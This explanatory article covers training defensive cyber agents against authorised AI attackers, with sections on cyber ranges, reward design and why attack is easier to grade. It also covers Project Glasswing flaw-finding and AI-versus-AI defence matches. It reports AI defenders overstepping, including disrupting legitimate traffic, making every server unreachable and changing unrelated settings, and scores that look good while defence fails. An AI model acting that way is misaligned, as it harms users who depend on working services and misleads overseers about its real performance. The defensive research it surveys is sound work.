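# Training defensive cyber agents with offensive ones, and why attack has been the easier side

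## Attacking agents, defending agents and the ranges where they train

Autonomous cyber defence uses AI agents to detect, investigate and stop attacks on computer networks with little or no human direction. One way to improve a defending agent is to train it against a second AI agent that breaks into a practice network with the owner's permission. Researchers call the attacker the red agent and the defender the blue agent. The colours and much of the method come from security exercises among people.

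### Red, blue and purple teams

*Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attacks on an organisation. A blue team defends against those attacks, and a neutral white team referees. The red team's job is to show which attacks succeed and which defences hold, so it has failed if it gets in everywhere but teaches the defenders nothing.

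In *TIBER-EU* (2025), the European Central Bank (ECB) describes purple teaming as a collaboration in which testers and defenders jointly find weaknesses in protection and detection. In each cycle, someone writes an attack, the red team runs it, both teams check which steps raised an alert, engineers repair the gaps, and the red team runs the attack again.

*Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a 2024 report by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes how the agency's red team spent about three months attacking a critical infrastructure organisation that had asked to be tested. The assessment included 13 events meant to provoke a reaction. In one, the red team created accounts with administrator rights over the network's Windows domain, and nobody noticed. The organisation had an alert for this, but it was switched off. After staff turned it on, the red team repeated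 the action and the alert appeared on the monitoring dashboard.

The cycle is slow. The software company GitLab's quickest purple-team exercises take one to two weeks, according to its handbook page *Red Team*. Full-scale tests are much rarer. EU rules require significant banks to undergo at least one every three years, according to *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*, by the law firm A&O Shearman. Networks change far more often than that, which is a large part of why automating the cycle is appealing.

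### One intrusion, stage by stage

A defender usually has to infer an attack from telemetry, the logs and sensor records that machines produce as they run. In 2025, CISA described a useful example, an intrusion at a large US federal agency in the summer of 2024.

| Stage | What the intruders did | Trace it left | A defender's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scanned a public-facing server for a known flaw | Scanner signatures in the web logs | Patch the flaw, block the source |
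| Initial access | Ran their own code on the server through that flaw | Web requests from the address behind the scan | Take the server offline and repair it |
| Persistence | Planted back doors and scheduled jobs, used valid accounts | New files, jobs and accounts | Remove them, reset the accounts |
| Discovery | Scanned the internal network | Endpoint logs, scan results on disk | Isolate a server that starts scanning its neighbours |
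| Command and control | Relayed traffic to a machine outside | An endpoint alert on the first server | Cut the outbound connection |
| Lateral movement | Moved on to a web server and a database server | Malware alerts on the database server | Isolate both servers |

Much of this evidence existed while the intruders were still inside. They entered on 11 July 2024, eleven days after the flaw became public. On 15 July the agency's endpoint tool, which watches individual machines for suspicious behaviour, raised an alert on the first server, but nobody looked at it. On 24 July the intruders used the same flaw to enter a second server. The web server they passed through had no endpoint protection. The agency responded only after alerts from the database server on 31 July. On 1 August it examined the affected machines remotely and contained the intrusion.

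A completed intrusion ends in theft or damage. In the earlier assessment, CISA's red team imitated a theft by sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. A web proxy probably stopped the first attempt, but the second succeeded. The organisation cut off the compromised host some hours after the data had left.

A single trace often looks harmless. In *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) built a practice attack with similar stages and point out that its traffic is recognisable as a whole but hard to spot as separate events. So a good defender has to connect the traces before the attacker reaches the goal.

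### A common catalogue of attacks

The stage names in the table come from ATT&CK, a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE (2026) describes it as based on real-world observations. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as persistence, and a technique is one way to achieve it, such as a scheduled job. The shared names let a red team and a blue team (or two research groups) check that they mean the same thing. GitLab's red team also keeps a heatmap of ATT&CK to track which attacker behaviour its exercises have covered.

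The October 2026 version of the ATT&CK catalogue lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks, with 703 detection strategies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). In April, MITRE split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to its earlier *Updates* (2026). Both CISA advisories predate the split and use the older names. A claim to detect some percentage of ATT&CK therefore means little unless it specifies the version and whether sub-techniques count.

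### Agents, harnesses and reinforcement learning

An AI agent is a program in which a model repeatedly takes in a situation, chooses a next step and receives the result. In this field the model may be a small neural network that picks from a short menu of actions, or a large language model that reads logs and writes commands. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, checks and limits. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) describes a defensive system in which one language-model agent suggests a repair to the network, another turns it into device commands within a fixed command budget, and a third criticises the result before anything runs. The harness sets the roles, the budget and the order of work.

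Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, set out the usual form for network defence. At each step the blue agent receives an observation, for example one bit per host to show whether a sensor has detected a compromise. It chooses an action, such as scanning a host or restoring it to a clean state, and receives a reward, which is just a number. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it to raise the expected total

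G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards to come and γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant ones count for less.

Their sample rewards are −2 for a compromised host, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. Suppose the −2 recurs at every step and γ is 1. Ignoring one compromised host for ten steps then scores −19, while restoring it in the first step and doing nothing afterwards scores −2.1. The agent learns from these totals that restoring is right, so no one has to tell it.

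The small penalty for restoring matters because a defender can always stop an attack by switching everything off. The score therefore has to include availability, meaning whether services keep working for legitimate users. For the same reason, many practice networks include green agents, which imitate ordinary users. Hicks and colleagues warn that without them a blue agent may learn to defend the network by disrupting normal traffic. Atish Dash, writing for the professional association ISACA, describes a hypothetical case in which an automated defender mistakes a quarter-end backup for data theft and revokes the administrator's credentials.

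### Simulated networks and cyber ranges

Trial and error on a working company network would be reckless, so the agents practise elsewhere. The option that needs few computing resources is a simulated network, a program in which hosts exist only as objects with variables and an attack changes those variables. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) uses the CybORG simulator, which also runs the CAGE challenges (public contests for defensive agents). The paper cites low resource use, simpler implementation and scalability as reasons for this choice.

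A cyber range is an isolated network of machines that run real operating systems and services, nearly always as virtual machines or lighter software containers. It costs more to build and run than a simulator, and it is slower. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained their defenders on 2 million simulated steps, then tested them over 134 episodes in a range of 37 virtual machines. Each episode lasted two hours, and the defender checked for new events every 30 seconds. At that pace, 2 million steps would have taken almost two years on a single range.

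A range can produce consequences that nobody programmed. In Nyberg and colleagues' range, one of the defender's actions cut a host off from other parts of the network. The first version of the action also stopped the host from sending alerts to the monitoring system, so the defender lost those alerts each time it used the action. Simulated users, who could at first turn machines on, kept restarting the ones that the defender had shut down. Frydman and colleagues argue that a simulator cannot reveal the side effects of a real configuration change, so they test repairs on emulated equipment that runs the manufacturers' own firmware.

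Researchers call the difference between the practice environment and a working network the sim-to-real gap. Hicks and colleagues attribute part of it to the simulation itself and part to how designers frame the task. A common framing fault is what participants in their workshop called "magic" observations, in which the simulator gives the agent direct information that a host is compromised. A defender on a real network has to discover this. A range only narrows the gap, because its users and attackers are still programs.

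### What a red agent can do for a blue agent

The most obvious use of a red agent is as a training opponent for a blue agent. The blue agent plays many games against it and learns from the rewards, so the range of attacks the red agent can produce limits what the blue agent can learn. Many published defenders have trained against scripted attackers, which follow fixed rules. Hicks and colleagues expect policies trained this way to transfer poorly. *Trident* (2026) trained a language-model attacker and found existing defenders consistently brittle against it.

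A red agent can also help grade defenders, because it can keep a complete record of what it did. Investigators of real intrusions never get such a record. Nyberg and colleagues used their attacker's activity log as the ground truth for scoring each defender, and the security company Dreadnode builds its Ares system around the same idea.

The remaining role is to generate tests. Hürten and colleagues' attacking programs produce correctly labeled network traffic for testing a detector. Frydman and colleagues run an attack, apply a repair, and run the same attack again. A repair passes only if the attacker makes less progress and two connectivity checks still succeed.

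An attacking agent is more useful as an opponent if it changes its behaviour, but in a before-and-after test the attack must stay the same. Frydman and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers so that they can attribute a difference between two runs to the repair. Their results therefore do not show how long a repair would hold up against someone who tries to get around it.

### Three meanings of "training"

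When a paper reports that a red agent "trained" a blue agent, it may mean any of three quite different things.

Training, in the strict sense, means changing a model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a small network learned over 2,500 simulated games of 200 steps each. Networks trained this way are hard to inspect. Nyberg and colleagues, who also updated weights, say they cannot directly interpret what behaviour their policies have encoded.

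A developer can instead leave the weights alone and rewrite the prompts and tools in the harness, which can make a large difference. With the same model and tool access, 46.7% of the repairs from Frydman and colleagues' team of specialised agents passed both tests, compared with 10.7% from a single agent doing all the jobs. People designed that division of labour, but an automated process can also revise a harness.

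The improvement may instead consist of new detection rules, which are stored queries that raise an alert when telemetry matches a pattern. These rules change the alerts that reach the model and its harness, but not the model or harness themselves. The account-creation alert in CISA's assessment was an improvement of this kind. An analyst can read, test and delete such a rule, which nobody can do with a single learned behavior stored in a model's weights.

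### Robustness and coverage

Whatever the method, the usual evidence of success is a score that rises during training. Robustness and coverage matter more to anyone who would rely on the defender. Robustness is how well its performance holds up against attackers it did not train on, and coverage is the share of attack steps or techniques it detects or stops.

A defender's training score cannot show robustness to other attackers because it comes from the attackers used in training. Nyberg and colleagues found that changing the attacker on the same network could make a learned defender worse than doing nothing. Their score deducts points for hosts the attacker controls and for hosts the defender disables. With simulated users present and an attacker that roamed widely, their best learned defender averaged −8,597, compared with −10,875 for doing nothing. Against an attacker that took the fastest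 path to its target, the same defender averaged −5,812, compared with −2,883 for doing nothing.

A detector can miss an attack it used to catch if the surrounding traffic changes. Hürten and colleagues trained a classifier that correctly labelled all of the data-theft traffic and 99.6% of the lateral movement on its home network. They also generated traffic from a version of the network in which harmless failed name lookups had raised one protocol's share of the traffic from about 20% to 90%. Shifts like this caused detection to collapse.

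A defender can score well while missing many kinds of attack, because the score combines everything into one number. It may earn most of its points by blocking one common route and never detect the others. Nyberg and colleagues discovered that a technical fault had hidden one type of attack step, connections to other parts of the network, from every defender throughout their evaluation. The average scores had not revealed the fault. Hicks and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes the target, and recommend recording, alongside the score, which hosts are attacked, how often and with what kind of attack.

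A defender can score well without doing anything. In some of Nyberg and colleagues' earlier runs, the attacker had stopped working properly, and the team mistook its poor results for successful defence. They found the fault only when they added a defender that did nothing and saw it score very well. After that, they began each day by running the attacker without a defender to check that it could still break in.

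## Why attack is easier to grade and so easier to train

A quiet network may mean that the defender is good or that the attacker is broken, and Nyberg and colleagues misread their early runs because of this ambiguity. An attacking agent's success is much harder to misread. This difference and a shortage of labelled logs probably explain most of attack's head start in training. Two other common explanations, that an attacker needs to succeed only once and that repairs are slow, concern networks in real use and would matter even if defenders were as easy to train as attackers.

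### A captured flag proves an attack

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organiser hides a string, called the flag, where only a successful attacker can read it. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested language models on 39 such challenges from a public set called Cybench. A program compared the string each model submitted with the correct flag, so nobody had to read what the model had done.

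That comparison can serve as a verifiable reward, a training score that a program computes from the result of an attempt. The agent attempts the same challenge many times. The program gives 1 to each attempt that returns the flag and 0 to the rest, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that cyber ranges suit reinforcement learning because an exploit either works or fails. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank CNAS, makes the same point about finding and exploiting flaws in code.

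Suppose a blue agent investigates the federal agency's intrusion from the previous section and correctly reports a compromised web server. The report is still poor if it misses the database server, puts the events in the wrong order or recommends a repair that leaves the back doors in place. Two competent analysts may also describe the same intrusion differently, so a grader cannot simply compare the report's text with a reference answer. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for incident-response agents, treats the quality of an investigation as hard to measure. It breaks each investigation into key findings, such as which storage the intruder opened with stolen credentials, and relies on experts to validate them.

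As a modest hypothetical example, suppose a training run needs 100,000 attempts. Grading them by comparing strings takes almost no time. If an analyst needs ten minutes to mark each investigation, marking them all takes about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

Attack is easier to grade partly because a single success proves that some route into the network works. That success also refutes a defender's claim that the network is safe, whereas a thousand failed attacks make the claim more believable without proving it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes the same imbalance in research on attacking AI models, where a paper can report one success under favourable conditions but readers expect a defence to hold everywhere. Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, an analyst's paper for the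 Futurum Group, concedes that the easy test for attack can reveal a weakness but never prove safety.

Attack's grading advantage mostly disappears in a simulated network. The simulator stores which hosts the attacker controls, so a defender's reward is as easy to compute as an attacker's. Researchers using simulators have concentrated on defence, and *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) calls attackers trained by reinforcement learning significantly underexplored by comparison. The grading argument therefore applies mainly to agents that work with real machines and logs.

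A reward that is easy to compute can still train an agent badly. Hicks and colleagues say one obstacle to training defenders is that security goals are hard to express as a single number. One response is to use a dense reward, which gives or deducts points for many intermediate events, while a sparse reward depends only on a few important outcomes. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) compared the two on simulated networks of 2 to 50 nodes, and the sparse rewards produced the best defenders. Those agents also used the disruptive restore action more sparingly, although their reward did not penalise it. This suggests that defence may not need elaborate scoring, at least where the scoring program can see the true state of every host.

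Language models can also investigate attacks well when someone has already written the questions and answers. Kassianik and colleagues tested them on BOTS v1, a public set of 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Three models earned more than 90% of the points, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 93.9%. But the set dates from 2017, and some models could answer a substantial share of the questions without looking at the logs. The agents also received context from earlier questions when answering 23 of the 31. A set of 31 questions is large enough for a reasonable test but far too small for training.

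Extra spending helped attack more than defence. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, increasing the limit per attack challenge from $0.80 to $2.10 raised the success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%. Doubling the limit per defensive question from $2.10 to $4.20 raised the score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The two comparisons cover different price ranges, so they do not measure the gap precisely. Kassianik and colleagues attribute defensive success more to careful searching and disciplined use of tools than to the amount of reasoning. A flag's recognisable format may also contribute to the gap, since the agent can use it to recognise when to stop trying.

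### Clean logs are alike and varied logs lack labels

To learn from examples, a defender needs logs in which someone has marked the lines that belong to an attack. An engineer who runs a scripted attack gets those labels with little extra work, because the script records what happened and when. But repeated runs of one script leave similar traces, so a detector can learn to recognize the script instead of the attack. Logs from a working company are far more varied, but they also contain an enormous amount of harmless activity and perhaps intrusions that nobody has noticed. Experts need time to label them as accurately as the scripted logs.

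In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) blame a lack of varied, well-labelled data for the scarcity of published work on how well language models investigate system logs. One of their own recordings lasted three minutes and contained 1,782,760 raw log lines, with a single lateral movement to find. They could label it because they had carried out the attack themselves and noted the time of each step.

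They also searched OpTC, the largest public collection of such logs, from the US defence research agency DARPA, but could identify only four usable cases of persistence and two of data theft. Their finished benchmark has 51 scenarios, 15 of which contain only harmless activity. That is enough to expose a weakness, such as the models' tendency to flag a lot of innocent behaviour, but it gives a model very little to learn from.

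Researchers can build many test cases from a few attacks. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 56 reconstructed attacks into 370 cases by varying which logs the investigator could see. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) generated 7,542 questions from one controlled cloud environment. Both methods add useful difficulty, but the number of test cases grows much faster than the number of different attacks they are based on.

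Attack data is also limited. Zhuo and colleagues point out that records of complex real attacks are hard to obtain, that publishing them raises ethical problems and that labelling malware takes expertise. But an attacking agent depends less on such records because it can produce its own examples by trying to capture a flag on a practice machine, and each attempt is labelled by whether it gets the flag. It also starts with an advantage from ordinary training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes AI's particular strength at finding flaws in public code to large datasets.

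Much of the data shortage therefore follows from the grading problem. If a program could grade investigations reliably, a blue agent could also generate its own labelled practice, as long as it had fresh attacks to investigate, which a red agent can supply.

### Does the attacker need to succeed only once?

The saying that defenders must be right every time while attackers need to be right only once is much older than AI agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to them, saying that an attacking agent needs only one gap while the defence must secure every path.

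Suppose a network has 20 independent routes in, and each is closed with probability 0.95. The probability that all of them are closed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so an attacker who can try every route finds a way in 64% of the time. To have a 90% chance of closing all 20, the defender would need to close each one with a probability of about 0.995. Small lapses add up quickly.

But getting in is seldom the attacker's goal. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, describes the reverse problem: the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to begin a response. Bianco, in *Five Lies and a Truth*, goes further and calls the usual saying harmful, because a wrong premise leads to bad decisions and demoralised defenders. Suppose the attacker has to take ten steps after entry, each with an independent 20% chance of detection. The probability of completing them unseen is

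0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

The two calculations are compatible. An attacker who must find an open route and then take the ten steps unseen succeeds with probability 0.64 × 0.11, or about 0.07. Several assumptions determine which calculation matters more.

Independence is the weakest assumption. If all 20 routes depend on the same configuration, they may be open or closed together, and in that case the probability that all are closed rises to 0.95. If the ten steps all depend on the same log, one missing sensor can hide all ten, and the attacker's chance of staying unseen rises from 0.11 to 0.80. This is why Bejtlich says the defender's advantage depends on visibility. He adds that security teams often do not own the machines they need to watch.

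A defender also has to act on a detection in time, which did not happen with the federal agency's first alert. If a defender acts promptly on only half of its detections, the chance of stopping the attack at each step falls from 20% to 10%, and the attacker gets through all ten steps with probability 0.35. Faster attacks make prompt action harder. Fabian (2026), who heads Google's red teams, warns in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* that AI agents often reach their goals before an analyst has time to review an alert. Shorter attacks also help the attacker. With only two steps after entry and a 20% chance of detection at each, the attacker stays unseen with probability 0.64.

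The number of attempts matters most. An attacker with a 7% chance of breaking into one organisation has about a 76% chance of breaking into at least one if they try 20 similar organisations. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI to help attackers mainly by making attempts so cheap that a low success rate is profitable. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* adds that defenders have to examine every alert the extra attempts produce.

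So the saying fits a criminal who will accept any victim and loses little by getting caught. It applies much less to a spy who needs one particular network, since a failed attempt can alert the target. Fabian expects the same division in the use of AI agents, with ransomware groups having good reason to adopt them and attackers pursuing specific targets hesitating to risk hard-won access on an unpredictable program. Defenders can also increase what an attacker loses by failing. Bianco notes that when defenders respond quickly to a detected indicator, such as an address or a tool, the attacker has to work to replace it.

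### Finding flaws has outpaced fixing them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. According to the update, progress used to be limited by how fast people could find flaws, and is now limited by how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them.

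Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but agreed that only 1,094 were high or critical. By the date of the update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

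Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still early in the usual 90-day period before publication. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

More than five months later the backlog was still there. The disclosure dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes gives these counts for open-source flaws of every severity:

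| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, compared with 14% of the serious ones in May. These percentages cover different groups of flaws, and the ledger includes reports from the last days of October, so they don't show that patching got worse, but they don't show it catching up either. Not every report went through every stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic says human triage and review is the slowest step before disclosure.

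Outsiders have questioned the numbers. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, complains that almost nothing has been patched and that Anthropic withholds the details needed to understand the data. Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability intelligence, checked the ledger about five months into the programme in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The ledger showed 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard claimed 421. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic later acknowledged in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many reported findings were duplicates, and removed them from the totals. The count of serious flaws is therefore doubtful, but the critics agree with Anthropic that few open-source flaws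 have been fixed.

Organisations that own their code have fixed flaws faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Users of a separate Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to companies repairing their own software. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) announced that support would gradually shift from finding flaws to fixing them. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches.

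An attacker can use one flaw as soon as the exploit works, but a defender has to get the flaw confirmed, repaired and tested, and then users have to install the new version. Anthropic's count of patched flaws doesn't cover whether users have installed the patches.

Whether the backlog is temporary depends on how many flaws there are. Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-day flaws, which attackers can use before a fix exists, as HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports. In that case, the current backlog would only need to be cleared once. Withers considers the supply of flaws in complex software effectively inexhaustible as long as it is built the way it is now, which would mean that stronger models will keep finding more. Firefox's 271 fixes show how much one well-staffed team can repair, but not how many flaws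 remain.

### What defenders have that attackers lack

A defender knows the network before the attack starts and can have a list of its machines, accounts and normal connections. An intruder has to explore, and may leave traces while doing so. Fabian counts this knowledge as one of two structural advantages for defenders, if they use it before an attacker maps the network. Many organisations do not have an accurate list of their own machines, so they have to work to gain this advantage.

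Defenders can also read their own source code. The *International AI Safety Report* cautions that results from tests in which an AI has the source code do not reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker cannot see. A company that scans its private software therefore gives its model an easier job than an outside attacker's model would have. Open-source projects lack this advantage because attackers can read the code too.

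The other advantage Fabian sees for defenders is the chance to use the same tools first. Glasswing was meant to create that chance by giving defenders a model that the public could not use. The head start may not last long. In August 2026, Fabian expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to match the leading models' cyber skills at the time within 6 to 12 months. The head start also has to reach the people who need it. *The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether schools, small companies and lone maintainers will get the defensive benefits at all.

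Withers adds that AI can watch a large network around the clock and that defenders can pool data, which is harder for attackers because they work in secret. He expects AI to favour defenders slightly, but he identifies trends that could reverse this. One is the cost of running the strongest models. If a thorough check costs $1,000 per system, the owner of 500 systems pays $500,000 to check them all, while an attacker who picks one system pays $1,000. Another is reliability, since a criminal can tolerate a tool that sometimes breaks things and a hospital cannot. Withers concludes that decisions about research and deployment can change the balance between attack and defence.

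The evidence so far fits that view better than it fits a fixed advantage for attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reviewed recent incidents and found that they did not establish a measured advantage for either side. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested attack and defense directly against each other and found them nearly even once defenders had to keep services running.

### Which causes better graders could remove

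A program can check some defensive measures, for example by testing whether a patch closes a specific hole or whether segmentation (dividing a network into separate zones) blocks a given path. Montenegro lists such measures himself, so he goes too far when he argues that the grading gap is structural and that no amount of model progress will give defence the success signal it lacks.

Researchers have also built automatic graders for investigations. *ExCyTIn-Bench* links pieces of evidence from an incident in a graph, then asks the agent to get from one piece to another. The second piece is the correct answer, so a program can mark the response. The best model scored 0.606 out of 1. Wang and colleagues specify in advance which log records are sufficient to support each attack action. They can check separately whether an agent retrieved those records and whether its report cited them. On average,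 agents retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the available logs could reveal, but their citations supported only 25.0%. Scoring retrieval and citation separately is more useful than giving a single pass mark. NVIDIA has already used verifiable rewards to train a model that writes and repairs detection rules.

The lack of an easy test for investigations is therefore an engineering problem, and so is much of the lack of labelled data. Both should shrink as people build better ranges and record more varied attacks. Even then, catching a known attack will not show that no other attack would work. All of these graders depend on an incident that someone has already recorded or reconstructed, so a good score does not guarantee that a defender would catch the next one.

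Patches are only partly easy to grade. A program can confirm that the original exploit no longer works and that the software still passes its tests. But as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out, a good fix must also avoid creating new flaws or breaking older functions, and a short list of tests cannot confirm that. Better graders could shorten the queue for review, but someone would still have to install the patch on every affected machine.

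## Tests that set attacking agents against defending agents

Attack's advantage in grading and training data would matter less if defending agents still beat attacking ones. Few researchers have tested this directly. Tests with an AI agent on each side have produced conflicting results, largely because they define a successful defence differently. The most striking recent result for attack comes from a network with no active defender.

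### Twenty-three matches with one model on both sides

The most direct comparison comes from *Cybersecurity AI*, published in October 2025 by researchers from several universities and Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company. They used a game on the training platform Hack The Box in which two teams each get an identical vulnerable Linux machine, then defend their own and attack the other team's. Each team had a red agent to attack and a blue agent to defend, working at the same time, and all the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. A match lasted 15 minutes. The blue agent started with administrator access to its machine, while the red agent got only its target's network address.

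The 23 matches produced 46 team deployments, and so 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

| What counts as success | Deployments out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red agent gains initial access to the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Blue agent patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Blue agent patches a flaw and services stay fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and no intruder gets in | 7 | 15.2% |

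Defence succeeded almost twice as often as attack when any patch counted as success, but about half as often when the defender also had to keep its services running and the intruder out. The requirement to keep services running caused the biggest drop, because 14 of the 25 teams that patched something failed to keep them fully available. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points for the disruption.

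Counting any patch as a success is generous to the defender, since a machine can have several holes. In the published match results, red agents got into 8 of the 25 patched machines and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones. Some may have got into the patched machines before the patch. Machines with obvious flaws are probably easier to patch and to attack, so these numbers don't show that patching was useless, but a patch clearly didn't guarantee that a machine was secure.

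The strictest definition has the opposite fault, because it gives no credit for a machine that stayed safe without a patch. The same match results allow a simpler count, in which every machine falls into exactly one group:

- An intruder got into 13 machines.
- Another 15 kept intruders out but lost some availability.
- The remaining 18 kept intruders out and stayed fully available.

By outcome alone, defence therefore succeeded on 18 machines and attack on 13. But on 11 of those 18 machines the blue agent had patched nothing, and the red agent had either failed or run out of time.

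The definition of a successful attack matters just as much. Initial access gives an attacker only a foothold, and six of the 46 red agents went on to capture the flag an ordinary user could read. One captured the administrator's flag.

The game's scoring doesn't settle the matter either. It awards up to 300 points for captured flags and up to 200 for availability. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. In ten of the other 11, both teams had the same attack score, so the team with the higher availability score won.

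### Why "no significant difference" does not mean a tie

*Cybersecurity AI* compares the rates with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two true rates were equal. That probability is 0.019 for initial access against any patch, below the usual threshold of 0.05. It is 0.81 for initial access against patching with availability, and 0.21 against the strictest definition. The paper concludes that attack and defence do not differ significantly under these last two constraints.

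That is a statement about how much the data can show. The range of plausible differences makes this clearer. With n attempts on each side and observed rates p₁ and p₂, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With n = 46, the interval for the difference between initial access (0.283) and patching with availability (0.239) runs from −13.6 to +22.3 percentage points, where positive values favour attack. The data are therefore compatible with a clear advantage for defence or a larger one for attack. Under the strictest definition, the interval runs from −3.6 to +29.7 points, which mostly favours attack.

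To show that two rates are roughly equal, researchers have to decide beforehand how small a difference would be negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin. With a margin of ten points, this would take about 150 attempts on each side, even if the observed rates were identical.

The 46 attempts may also provide less evidence than 46 independent attempts would. Both teams in a match worked on the same kind of machine, and in 16 of the 23 matches either both patched something or neither did. The paper calls its method conservative because it treats these paired results as independent, but doing so can make the evidence look stronger than it is when results cluster like this.

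People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and limits on access to the model slowed them down. The researchers couldn't always tell whether an attack failed because the defence was good, because a flaw went undiscovered or because the agent was idle. Hack The Box discontinued the game in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the matches there with a newer model.

Alias Robotics also has a commercial interest in the finding that defence can keep up if it adopts AI. It develops CAI, the agent software used on both sides, and the paper ends by recommending CAI to defenders. However, the paper includes the result of every match, so readers can recount them, and the data support its more modest claim that attack doesn't always have the advantage.

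### AI defenders on larger networks

The same company has since run tests on whole networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) sent an attacker based on Claude Opus 4.6 into the same networks with and without AI defenders. This measures a defender's contribution better, because the undefended run shows what the attacker could do without AI defenders in the way.

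On an undefended network of six machines, the attacker captured all six flags within an hour. With a single defender on one web server, the attacker still captured four, because it went through a second server with an equivalent flaw. When the defender had administrator access to every machine, the attacker captured none.

In a test on a 30-machine network, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags without a defender and none against the defender with full access. But that defender's firewall rules had made every server unreachable, which a real company would call an outage. The researchers scored the test by captured flags, so the defence counted as a complete success, although it would have failed the availability test in the Hack The Box matches.

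Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies practice networks to armed forces and governments. In these exercises, the defender had a map of the network, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. On a network modelled on a technology company, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace. On a military network, the attacker took all 16 machines when unopposed and none against the defender.

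A smaller defending model from Alias Robotics did much worse on the company network. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, and would have ranked first in a test that measured only detection speed. But it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 more contests on the same two networks. The attacker, again Opus 4.6, imitated five known government-linked hacking groups. It broke into the company network in all ten attempts, compromising 2 to 12 machines each time. All ten attempts on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Changing the defender's model or the imitated group didn't alter this pattern, which suggests that the network mattered more than either.

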